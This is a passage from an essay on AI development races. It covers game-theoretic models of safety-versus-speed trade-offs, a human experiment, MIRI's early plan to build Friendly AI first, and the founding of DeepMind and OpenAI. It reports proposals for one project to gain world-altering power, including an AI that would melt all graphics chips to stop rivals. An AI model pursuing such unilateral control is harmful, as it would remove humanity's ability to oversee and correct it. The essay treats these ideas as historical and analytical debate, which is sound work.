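Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them, and favouring research in which teams gain little by being careless. Their most surprising suggestion, and the one that has held up worst, is that teams with high enmity might keep their progress secret, though they note that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

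### The cliff in the scoring

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, even if it leads by only a millionth. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post that grew out of work with Nuño Sempere, attributes much of the race to this rule. A team just behind its rival can go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up almost no safety, so it always benefits from doing so, and the rival then has the same reason to cut safety too.

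Replace the cliff with a slope, so that a little more speed buys only a slightly better chance of winning, and cutting corners has to pass a test. A team should move resources from safety to speed only if

In the 2013 model, a team gains by cutting safety when the percentage fall in its chance of safe AI, divided by the percentage rise in its chance of winning, is less than the share of value lost if the rival wins instead.

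Suppose a team thinks a rival's victory would be worth 60 percent as much as its own, after allowing for the rival's carelessness, so that losing the race would mean losing 40 percent of the value. Skipping a test that lowers its chance of safe AI by 5 percent then makes sense only if doing so raises its chance of winning by more than 12.5 percent. Teams that reason this way may still cut corners, but they no longer do so automatically.

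The cliff also explains why information is so harmful in the 2013 model. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, pointed out in a comment on the post that ignorance about rivals makes the cliff less sharp. He thought such cliffs were mostly absent in reality anyway, because nobody can be sure who will win and a company that comes second can still earn a lot.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, formalized this objection. They kept the 2013 model's scores, applied them to two states, and added luck. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(mk₁)/[exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)], where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, and 73 percent when m is 10. The 2013 model is the case in which m is infinite.

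Learning about a rival's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so making capabilities public is usually safer than each state knowing only its own. A secrecy policy based on the 2013 result could therefore have increased the danger.

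It is hard to say how decisive the real AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one, which fits language models fairly well. But in an earlier draft of the same work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery, Park and Trager point out that developers can progress through either more computing power or better algorithms, which makes the winner harder to predict.

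The draft also objects to the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, since a losing team's system may be dangerous too. The race is riskier when the losers are counted, partly because weaker teams take less care and partly because each team leaves some of the safety work to the others, as countries do with cutting carbon emissions.

### When safety is not a fixed price

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit, and nobody learns anything during the race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, instead let two states choose in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. Research that makes the technology safer can increase the total danger, because a state may deploy a powerful version that it would otherwise not have deployed. They call this risk compensation. Once the technology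 is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce the total danger.

In the 2013 model, when everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the race is most dangerous when the lead is narrow. But in the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that is very hostile to the leader and moderately far behind may be more dangerous than one that has caught up, because it can win only by cutting corners. A state that is hopelessly behind, or not very hostile, tends to wait. A policy of keeping a rival slightly behind could therefore raise the risk, at least if hostility is high.

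The teams in all these models also know the payoffs, but real developers do not. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, lets readers use sliders to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. A developer who underestimates that chance may race when a better-informed one would stop.

### Are developers right to hurry?

Katja Grace argues that people who see AI companies hurrying too easily conclude that hurrying is in the companies' interest. Grace compares AI to a "Trojan horse race", in which rival cities drag giant wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do. None of them knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so seeing other cities pull is a poor reason to join in. Grace thinks this matters because developers use the race to excuse imposing risks on other people and not seeking an agreement.

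In the 2013 model, this objection is largely about the value of e, the teams' enmity. Take five teams with µ = 2 that know nobody's capability. They will all choose full safety if en is no more than 2, which means an enmity of 0.4 or less. Suppose their real enmity is 0.3, but each believes that a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Their actual interests would lead them to choose full safety and avoid any chance of disaster, but because of this belief they hurry, choosing a safety level of 0.4 and running a 60 percent chance of disaster.

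Enmity depends on what the winner could do to the losers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the first state to build AGI may not gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate the rest), and that racing would increase the dangers of both AI and nuclear war. If so, states have less reason for enmity than supporters of a race believe, and would do better to cooperate.

A team with no enmity can still have a reason to cut safety if its rival is careless. Suppose a careful team has a 10 percent chance of winning, and its AI would be safe with probability 80 percent, compared with 20 percent for its rival's. The overall chance of safe AI is then 26 percent. Suppose also that the careful team could become as careless as its rival and get an even chance of winning, or go part of the way and get a proportionate share of both changes. Its best choice is to go three-eighths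 of the way, which gives it a 25 percent chance of winning with AI that is safe with probability 57.5 percent. The overall chance of safe AI rises to about 29 percent. The 2018 post considers this kind of case. After readers corrected its algebra, the rule was that such a team should cut safety only if its starting chance of winning is below 25 percent.

This example is the best case for a developer who says it must stay near the front because others are worse. The gain is only about three percentage points, and it depends on the rival not speeding up in response. It also depends on the developer being right that it is more careful, which nearly every developer believes about itself.

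### Does a shared danger slow anyone down?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large danger need not make rivals stop, though a disaster would hurt them all. If a team would suffer the same disaster whether it won or lost, the disaster makes no difference when it compares the two, and only the fear of coming second remains. The argument holds as long as stopping does not make the disaster less likely.

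Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar result in a model of firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that leaves the market still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why an executive would warn about AI and still build it, though ambition could also explain it.

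A firm has more reason to stop if stopping leads its rival to stop too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same pace until each stops for good, and the danger grows with the level the leading firm has reached. If each firm can instantly see the other stop, neither goes past the point where pulling ahead of a stopped rival would earn too little to justify the added risk. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and also stop. Both may still go further than a single firm with no competitor would.

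This restraint can fail if each firm takes a long time to find out that its rival has stopped, or if each distrusts the other and thinks it quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. In either case, both may race until disaster strikes, and neither gains by stopping alone. Greater openness does not always help at first, because when trust is only moderate, somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

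The 2013 result about information therefore gives little guidance on whether to monitor an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues studied what happens when teams learn how strong their rivals are, whereas monitoring is meant to show whether a rival has stopped. A pause is very hard to sustain without that knowledge.

In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, firms can pause and start again, and faster safety research makes restraint easier. But if the danger is low enough for racing to be an equilibrium, two firms that expect each other to race may keep racing even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI does. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so a firm that also cared about the public would be easier to restrain.

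The length of the race also matters. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, imagined a population of developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. Developers who ignore safety take over if the prize is close, but if it is far away, those who stay safe as long as their rivals do can prosper, because they have many rounds to respond to a rival's carelessness. This suggests that agreements are easier to keep while developers think AGI is distant, although fewer people see the need for them then.

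Competition can even make firms wait too long. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms sometimes release a product too early to get ahead of a rival, and sometimes hold back so that the rival takes the risk of trying it first. The outcome depends partly on how much a firm gains by releasing first. A forecaster who knew only that AI companies would compete could not have predicted whether competition would make them release earlier or later.

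### Whether more competitors make it worse

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams raises the danger in most cases. Polborn (2025) reached the opposite result in a model of dangerous contests such as the race for the atomic bomb. In that model, a second competitor creates the danger, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. All players end up equally active even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last.

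A year later, Mattias Polborn and two other economists found that more firms make the race riskier. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. The difference shows that the effect of adding competitors depends on what resources they have to compete with.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it safer when there are few firms, because each has more to devote to safety. The popular proposal to limit how much computing power each company may use could therefore delay AGI but make it less safe when there are few firms. They also find that a firm that credibly commits to going slowly can lead the others to slow down.

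Gan is less hopeful about this. In the November 2026 model of three laboratories, if one slows to the pace that would be best for all, the others slow only partway, and the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone. Each laboratory also races harder when there are more of them. However, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the best common pace. Real companies publish late and withhold a good deal, so this result describes an ideal case.

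Gan's numbers also depend on the race being long and dangerous enough. No strength of prize reproduces the speed that Gan assumes if racing laboratories would take less than about 13 months to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Laboratories might still race in these cases, but the model could not explain the assumed speed.

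### Putting people in the game

All these models produce theorems or calculations, whose conclusions follow if the assumptions are true. Two models with different assumptions can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct. However, a theorem about firms that always maximise their payoff is not evidence that people behave that way. Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people do, using the two-firm game, which they adapted from the 2019 model.

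They recruited 471 people through the website Prolific. Most of those who dropped out ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The 338 in the main analysis made 2,888 decisions. Each player chose one of six gambles, as a measure of their taste for risk, and then ran an imaginary company against another player. Players could see both companies' progress, earnings, accumulated risk and last choice. Winning the race was worth £2.

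| Maximum risk of a setback | Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| **10 percent** | 97 | 64% |
| **60 percent** | 105 | 56% |
| **90 percent** | 136 | 56% |

In the planned comparison, between 60 and 90 percent, the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. Players who had picked riskier gambles were also no more likely to cut corners. Many players took risks with very poor expected returns. At 90 percent, two players who always cut corners could each expect about 7 units over nine rounds, compared with 59 each for two who were always safe.

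Players facing a 10 percent risk cut corners more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. But Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version after seeing how people had behaved in the first two, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version. After they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in corner-cutting was no longer statistically significant.

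The evidence that players copied each other is inconclusive. When both companies were level and a player had just been safe, the odds that the player would make an unsafe choice next were about 90 percent higher if the opponent had just made one. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the increase was only about 33 percent and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start. The effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the main analysis.

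The experiment also cannot show that competition made anyone less careful, because every player had a rival and a prize to win. To test that, some players would have to develop the same technology alone. Unlike these players, real companies face customers, regulators and their own staff, and they don't know the chance of a disaster. They also compete for billions of dollars over years, instead of a few pounds over twenty minutes.

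Nobody has measured e or µ for a real AI company, so researchers can't use the theorems or the experiment to determine how much safety any particular company has given up. To find out whether a rival's progress led a company to shorten its safety tests, they need to examine what the company knew about its rivals at the time and how it treated the same tests when no rival was close.

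## The plan for one small team to build safe AI first

The first organisation to plan for safe superintelligence, the Singularity Institute, intended to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins. He then expected a superintelligent machine to have good goals by default, so he thought the sooner somebody built one, the better. A year later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated good goals as something the designers would have to supply. He used the term "Friendly AI" for a superintelligence that reliably acts for human good.

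In an early announcement, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky said the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve itself. This program was meant to become the first AI to surpass people. The Singularity Institute was also starting to urge other projects to adopt Friendly AI, so its founders knew from the beginning that other projects existed.

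In 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it became less committed to building AI itself. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran it, explains in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or something equivalent to it, creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less sure this was wise, and they compromised on new bylaws, under which MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human intelligence itself. Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would not need to build one, and noted that few people gave a non-profit much chance of being first.

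Later that year the two of them defended their strategy to Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors on where to give, and two young scientists at Stanford, the computer science graduate student Jacob Steinhardt and the biophysicist Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), contains Yudkowsky's shortest version of the plan. He argued that civilisation was not handling the problem, so they should "just go do it". The work had to happen in a project that had cared about safety from the ground up, though not necessarily in "MIRI's basement". He had little hope of handing safety results to some other project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world.

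Muehlhauser then conceded that the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", with a very different architecture from anything a safety-minded team would build. Amodei guessed that Google would have a general system for machine vision within ten or twenty years. So in 2013 the participants had already named a likely competitor and roughly identified the method that went on to win, and they expected the safe method to be slower.

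### Rivals as a deadline

Yudkowsky wanted to hurry because somebody else would otherwise build an unfriendly machine. But this treats competitors as a fixed deadline, when real competitors watch each other, raise money and speed up. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out this gap by asking whether anyone was doing anything about rival projects "besides just rushing to finish Friendly AI".

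The Institute's plan only had to meet a deadline because Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff. In a 2008 book chapter, he described a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on whichever machine first becomes intelligent enough to improve itself and build its own infrastructure. On this view, a team that finished a month later would be too late to matter. A small group could win if progress was limited by ideas rather than money, and the winner would never have to compete again.

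A fast takeoff would also let a team give up more performance for safety and still stay ahead. If AI becomes a thousand times more capable in a week, a team that gives up 99 percent of that capability for safety is still ten times ahead of a rival one week behind. If AI instead becomes three times as efficient every year, a six-month lead is worth a factor of about 1.7, and a team loses its lead if it gives up more than about 42 percent of its performance for safety. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalls that people there reasoned much as in the first case, thinking a safe system could be far less efficient than it might have been because it would be so far ahead of the competition.

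A fast takeoff is a problem for the plan because it makes being first worth almost everything. In the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this is the most decisive race possible, and teams cut safety most in decisive races. The plan therefore worked best if Yudkowsky was right about takeoff and hardly anyone else with money believed it. Yet the Institute was trying to persuade people of it, because it could not explain the danger otherwise.

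A commenter on Yudkowsky's blog posts made a simpler objection in about 2008. A team that insists on solving Friendliness before building anything has more work to do than a team that does not care about it. If Friendliness is the harder part, the careful team will probably not be first. A fast takeoff does not help, because the careful team has to win before takeoff begins.

### Would there be one winner?

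Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed the plan's premise in a debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, which MIRI (2013) published as a book. Hanson saw past growth as the sum of very many small innovations that spread from one firm to the next. He pictured AI as a whole industry in which each firm makes a small part of the product, several others compete to make the same part, and no single improvement puts anyone far ahead.

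Yudkowsky answered with the example of human evolution, in which a fairly modest change in brains separated people from other apes and gave people control of the planet. The economist James Miller added that an AI could use materials and structures that evolution never reached, and that tiny self-copying factories might double in number every hour. Hanson wrote in *Miller’s Singularity Rising* that he did not see how any of this implied that one human-level machine could, within weeks, become more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

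Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, reopened the argument in February 2018 with the essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already changing it. He considered the evolutionary example a poor guide because evolution was not selecting apes for skill with technology, whereas developers try to make every version useful. To make the disagreement testable, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

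"Slow" is a misleading word for that, since the economy now takes more than twenty years to double. But the difference matters a great deal for a safety plan, because if AI improves in steps over years, many developers will have nearly equal systems, and a safe design will have to keep up with unsafe ones the whole time.

By late 2026 the world looks much more like the one Hanson and Christiano described than the one Yudkowsky described in 2008. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at or near the frontier, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. Christiano's economic test remains open, because the economy has not yet doubled in four years or in one. A fast final stage is also possible, now that AI does a growing share of AI research. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had not seen this work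 significantly speed up its progress. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, then called AI's contribution a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

The plan for one small team to build safe AI first has already failed. Rich competitors had years to see that AI was becoming useful, and they used that time to build it themselves. If a fast takeoff happens now, it will start inside a large company with close rivals.

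### Warnings from the same circle

People close to the Institute had written about competition well before this. Some writers had wanted regulation to slow AI down, and enthusiasts had answered that it would fail because countries compete, just as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman asked how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds.

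In a 2011 abstract with Stuart Armstrong, Shulman described the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. A lead of a few months in AI might put a country many generations of technology ahead of its rivals, an advantage no nuclear power ever achieved. Developing AI could itself cause a catastrophe, before anybody used it as a weapon. Inspectors would also struggle, as Joy had warned, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers. States would therefore gain more from an AI agreement than they had from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to reach one.

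Shulman and Armstrong argued that haste would reduce safety. More computing power speeds progress, but people can't supervise an AI in detail when it works at superhuman speed or runs as a great many copies. They also predicted that the powers with the most optimistic or careless view of the risk would lead. Armstrong helped turn their argument into the 2013 model.

They were wrong, or at least premature, about states, because companies have led. One reader of the abstract asked at the time whether a corporate race deserved attention as well. They were also too pessimistic about inspection, because the most capable models need huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Their point about large leads has lasted better. According to an article in War on the Rocks, some arms-control agreements rest on both sides accepting that they are equally vulnerable, and a race for a lasting monopoly may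 offer no such basis for restraint.

In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), James Miller considered a firm that might either earn trillions from AGI or destroy the value of money, for example by causing human extinction. Suppose the firm has a 10 percent chance of success and would repay five dollars for every dollar invested if it succeeded. If failure is harmless but wipes out the investment, investors expect to get back only 50 cents on the dollar, so they don't invest. Now suppose the firm switches to a plan with the same chance of success, but under which failure kills everyone. Investors then get back five times their stake in every future where money still matters, which makes the more dangerous plan the better investment.

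In MIRI's interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Miller explained why few investors would refuse to invest. Like the firms in Dziuda's account, an investor who stays out still faces the danger, because somebody else will provide the money, and so may as well share in the profits.

In a reply printed with the chapter, Hanson accepted the logic but called the assumptions extreme, since they require one firm to build the whole system and remake the world overnight. He also thought such a firm would probably be private. Most private firms have a controlling owner, who would take into account the futures in which money is worthless.

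Investors have put enormous sums into companies whose own leaders warn of catastrophe, as Miller broadly forecast. It is much less clear that his mechanism explains this, because most investors may not believe the warnings. Miller also thought a firm might deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for Friendly AI, but no company is known to have done so.

In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, thought the American military would take over a promising project from Google or Goldman Sachs unless it was already secretly ahead of them. He also considered a race between the United States and China a reasonable possibility. Citing the 2013 model, he expected competitors to skimp on safety. His remedies included better treaties and better ways of checking compliance with them. They also included less nationalism,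 because Americans and Chinese would have no reason to race if neither cared who won.

Tomasik's main forecast has failed so far, because no government has seized a leading AI company, but his guess about China was good. In the comments on the post, Miller quoted a scenario from his own book in which an American president considers letting the United States and China monitor each other's programmes. The president realises that each country would show the other a fake programme, and orders the real American programme to hurry. In the scenario, nobody can find the Chinese programme because it has just twenty engineers.

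The Institute paid Shulman's salary for years and had Miller as a research adviser, and Tomasik posted on the forum Yudkowsky had started, so the planners certainly had access to these warnings. But the people who gave the warnings did not conclude that the plan was a mistake. Tomasik suspected that research like MIRI's did more good than work on international cooperation, and he recommended cooperation work mainly to donors who did not want to fund MIRI.

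### Wei Dai's case against the plan

Wei Dai did think it was a mistake. Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, suggested in 2004 that the Institute might achieve more if it spent more of its effort warning people about unsafe AI. Dai thought it could also study how to make people more intelligent. Dai later proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, and delaying AI until they were old enough to work on it.

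In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai argues that the plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy, and that people could have known this at the time.

One objection is philosophical. To give a machine good goals, the team needed a theory of what makes something good, and it planned to use Yudkowsky's own. Philosophers have long disagreed about this question, and Dai thinks nobody should settle it on a deadline and then build the answer into a machine that will run the world.

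Another objection is that a few people could never have been sure enough that their design was safe, because they could have made mistakes that none of them would notice. A careful team would have seen this and never switched the machine on, which made the plan pointless, and a team that did switch it on would have been reckless. Dai compares this with cryptography, where experts have published proofs that a system was secure, invited the whole field to attack it, and still found years later that an assumption was wrong.

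Dai also objects that success would have given a small group world-altering power. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known about the plan, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules to go ahead. Finally, Dai says the plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to get attention.

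Only this last objection is directly about competition, and Dai does not argue that MIRI would have lost. But competition also underlies other objections on the list, because a safety-minded team that decides to win a race has to accept much of what Dai finds reckless in the plan. A team with no competitors could publish its design, let thousands of people search it for errors, and wait twenty years for philosophers and the public to come round. MIRI could not plan on any of this because it needed speed and secrecy.

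Dai argues more broadly that the early safety researchers ignored or played down the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a pause of perhaps several decades. One reader, who had believed since the early 1990s that a pause would never happen, replied that many people had considered the idea and reached the same conclusion. This fairly answers the claim that they ignored the idea, but it does not explain why they so seldom told the public that their own research might need decades more than it was going to get.

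### Three defences

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that Dai was attacking a claim nobody had made. As Byrnes understood it, the case for the plan was always that it was very bad but every other plan was worse. On that understanding, Dai would have to show that some alternative was better, not just list the plan's faults.

Dai's alternative was to make people smarter first. Another reply in the same discussion objected that existing geniuses have contributed more to unsafe AI than to safety, so a world with more of them would probably reach the same outcome sooner. A big international project would face Dai's objections too. It would still have to choose a moral theory, miss hidden problems, and leave somebody with enormous power.

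Byrnes is right that plans need to be compared, but the comparison has to include how likely each one is to be carried out. Even a well-designed plan to be first is worth little to a team that will almost certainly not be first. Warning people and studying treaties did not depend on being first.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that building a world-altering AI was ever the main plan. He spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. In that time, he says, they were trying to make progress on alignment, create a public field of research and improve the judgement of people who would make the important decisions. When Taylor recalled talk at MIRI of using AI to melt all the world's graphics chips so that nobody could build a dangerous system, Habryka answered that saying someone ought to do it is very different from planning to do it.

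Both accounts can be true, because they cover different years. The early announcement makes clear what the Institute wanted to do in its first years, and Yudkowsky was still talking that way in 2013. Around 2015 or 2016, MIRI changed its goal from a machine that would carry out humanity's deeper wishes to a more limited one that would do a single task, such as stopping others from building dangerous AI. It is unclear how far MIRI still expected to build that machine itself, partly because it later kept much of its research secret. After rereading the old debates, Habryka was more convinced than before that people had seriously argued for building it.

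Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, offers the best defence of MIRI's plan. He says it was the kind that fails gracefully. MIRI would start with agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner makes decisions and changes itself, and would build nothing until it understood this. The mathematics proved too hard, and the result was unfinished theory. A company that trains ever larger models without understanding them has no such natural stopping point.

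In response, Dai cites a worry from years earlier that the mathematics would help people who did not care about safety, though others thought it had more to do with keeping a machine's goals stable than with making it powerful. Dai also thinks the harmless outcome was partly luck, because MIRI's ideas fell well short of working. If they had almost worked, an overconfident team might have switched on a machine with a flaw the team had missed.

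### What leaving competition out cost

MIRI gave up this plan mainly because alignment was harder than its researchers had hoped, not because of competition. By 2020, its leaders were saying that their newest line of research had largely failed.

If the theory had worked, though, rivals would very probably have beaten MIRI. It would have had to build a new kind of AI from nothing while companies spent billions of dollars on the "kluge" that Muehlhauser had described. The plan would have failed because of the planners' mistake about takeoff, but they never got far enough for it to matter.

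The direct loss was therefore only some years of work by a few dozen people, and part of that work is still useful to others. The work they put off may be a larger loss. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented a draft treaty by MIRI staff in August 2025, sixteen years after Shulman's paper on arms control. In 2013, when DeepMind was already three years old, MIRI had moved its effort away from strategy and towards mathematics. Muehlhauser's reasons were that nobody else was likely to do the technical work, that it would attract abler people and bring some strategic insights, and that other groups were now doing strategy research.

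Nobody knows whether an earlier start would have helped. In 2009 no government was worried about superintelligence, and a treaty proposal from a tiny non-profit would most likely have gone unread. It might also have done harm. Before Tomasik published his post in 2013, a friend told him that governments might start an AI arms race sooner if they took the idea seriously.

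## Three companies founded with safety in mind: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Entrepreneurs took superintelligence seriously before any government did. Between 2010 and 2021, people who feared what AI might do founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and these companies now build most of the world's strongest models. OpenAI's founders wanted to stop DeepMind from getting to AGI alone. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, hoping to do the same work more carefully.

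### DeepMind and the hope for one project

Yudkowsky played a part in DeepMind's founding. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, reportedly first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and later gave his own talks about the danger. In 2010 Legg and Demis Hassabis, who became chief executive, needed money, and Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel at an event Thiel co-hosted with the Singularity Institute. Sebastian Mallaby reports in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, that the recommendation mattered a lot because Thiel had known Yudkowsky for years and had never heard him recommend a company before. Thiel's partner Luke Nosek then did the most to secure the investment.

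In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic, and the record supports a more modest view of Yudkowsky's influence. He helped DeepMind get early money when few investors would listen, but Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his youth, and DeepMind's methods did not come from the Institute. There is also no sign that DeepMind's founders hurried because they expected the Institute to succeed. This weakens Wei Dai's charge that the Institute's plan to build AI drew others into the race. Yudkowsky's talks and introductions drew them in, and the Institute would probably have had much the same effect if it had only warned people.

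Hassabis hoped that a single project would build AI first, with no serious rival. He thought this "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI, Mallaby writes in a passage quoted in *Book review*, a LessWrong essay about the history. He imagined elite scientists working together in a secluded research centre, much as they had on the Manhattan Project. It was an odd hope for a man whom Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the most competitive person he had ever met, according to millicosm in *Book Review*.

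DeepMind was better placed to carry out this plan than the Singularity Institute had been, because it had money and some of the best researchers. But the plan also required the other good researchers to join and everybody with comparable money to stay out. By early 2014 Hassabis had strong evidence that this would not happen. Thiel had stopped investing in late 2012, partly because he found DeepMind too mainstream. Facebook had opened its own AI laboratory and offered more for DeepMind than Google did. Elon Musk, an early investor, also tried to buy DeepMind. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could supply enough computing power.

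DeepMind's founders made safety a condition of the sale to Google. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026) lists two terms, a ban on weapons uses and an independent committee to oversee the deployment of AGI. These terms would have limited what Google did with DeepMind's work, but not what other developers did. They also did not last at Google. Google never named the members of its ethics board, and in 2021 it ended talks with DeepMind's leaders, who had spent years asking for a legally separate structure. In 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. According to The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, Mallaby documents the failure of every such experiment in governance, including a review panel for DeepMind's health work.

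One of DeepMind's safety meetings may have helped a competitor. In 2015 DeepMind invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board at Musk's company SpaceX. They heard DeepMind's plans, and both were among OpenAI's backers when it launched that December. Mallaby reports that Hassabis felt double-crossed. DeepMind's safeguards had been built around Hassabis, who gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory in August 2026 and became its chair, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

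### OpenAI and the question of who would win

Musk later sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit to hold the technology for the world. A month later he sent a plan to build the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement" and a small governing board that would include Musk.

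Altman argued that he should help build AI because nobody could stop it. This assumes that a second project would make the outcome better, and he gave little reason to believe that beyond distrust of Google.

Musk felt that distrust more strongly. In February 2016 he told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, because he thought its philosophy was one mind to rule the world. He wanted to pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers. The two groups agreed about the danger and had sat in the same safety meeting, yet their relationship fits what the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues calls high enmity, which leads teams to give up safety. The model also gives a rough idea of how much a newcomer can raise the risk. If µ is 2, enmity is 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, two teams take every precaution,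 but adding a third raises the chance of disaster to one in three.

OpenAI's founders soon had the same worry about each other. In 2017 they concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing, and Musk wanted control of the company they planned to set up to raise the money. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who led the research and engineering, wrote to him that September that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, so they did not want a structure that would let Musk do the same. According to his notes of a conversation that year, Brockman predicted that they would soon look back on the days when DeepMind was their only enemy. Musk left the board in February 2018, after telling the others that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google.

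The founders' emails are private messages among allies, and lawyers on both sides selected them, so they don't give a complete picture. But they are good evidence of what the founders expected. The founders saw a race with Google from the first message and planned to win it.

### Alexander's objection

OpenAI's public answer to the problem of control was to share its work with everyone. Scott Alexander attacked this within a week of the launch, in a December 2015 essay called *Should AI Be Open?* He argued that if AI becomes dangerous slowly, wide access might stop any one company from dominating. But if takeoff is fast and a safe machine is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing the research also gives it to careless people, who will finish first because they skip the extra work. A careful team with a secret lead can use the extra time to work on safety, but it loses that lead if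 it publishes.

The 2013 model supports his view when all the teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team can then take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows, so if it has no lead, it can take none.

Hassabis sent the essay to Musk. Sutskever replied privately in January 2016, less than a month after the founders announced OpenAI, and accepted much of the essay's argument. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results. He thought sharing the science was still the right policy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed.

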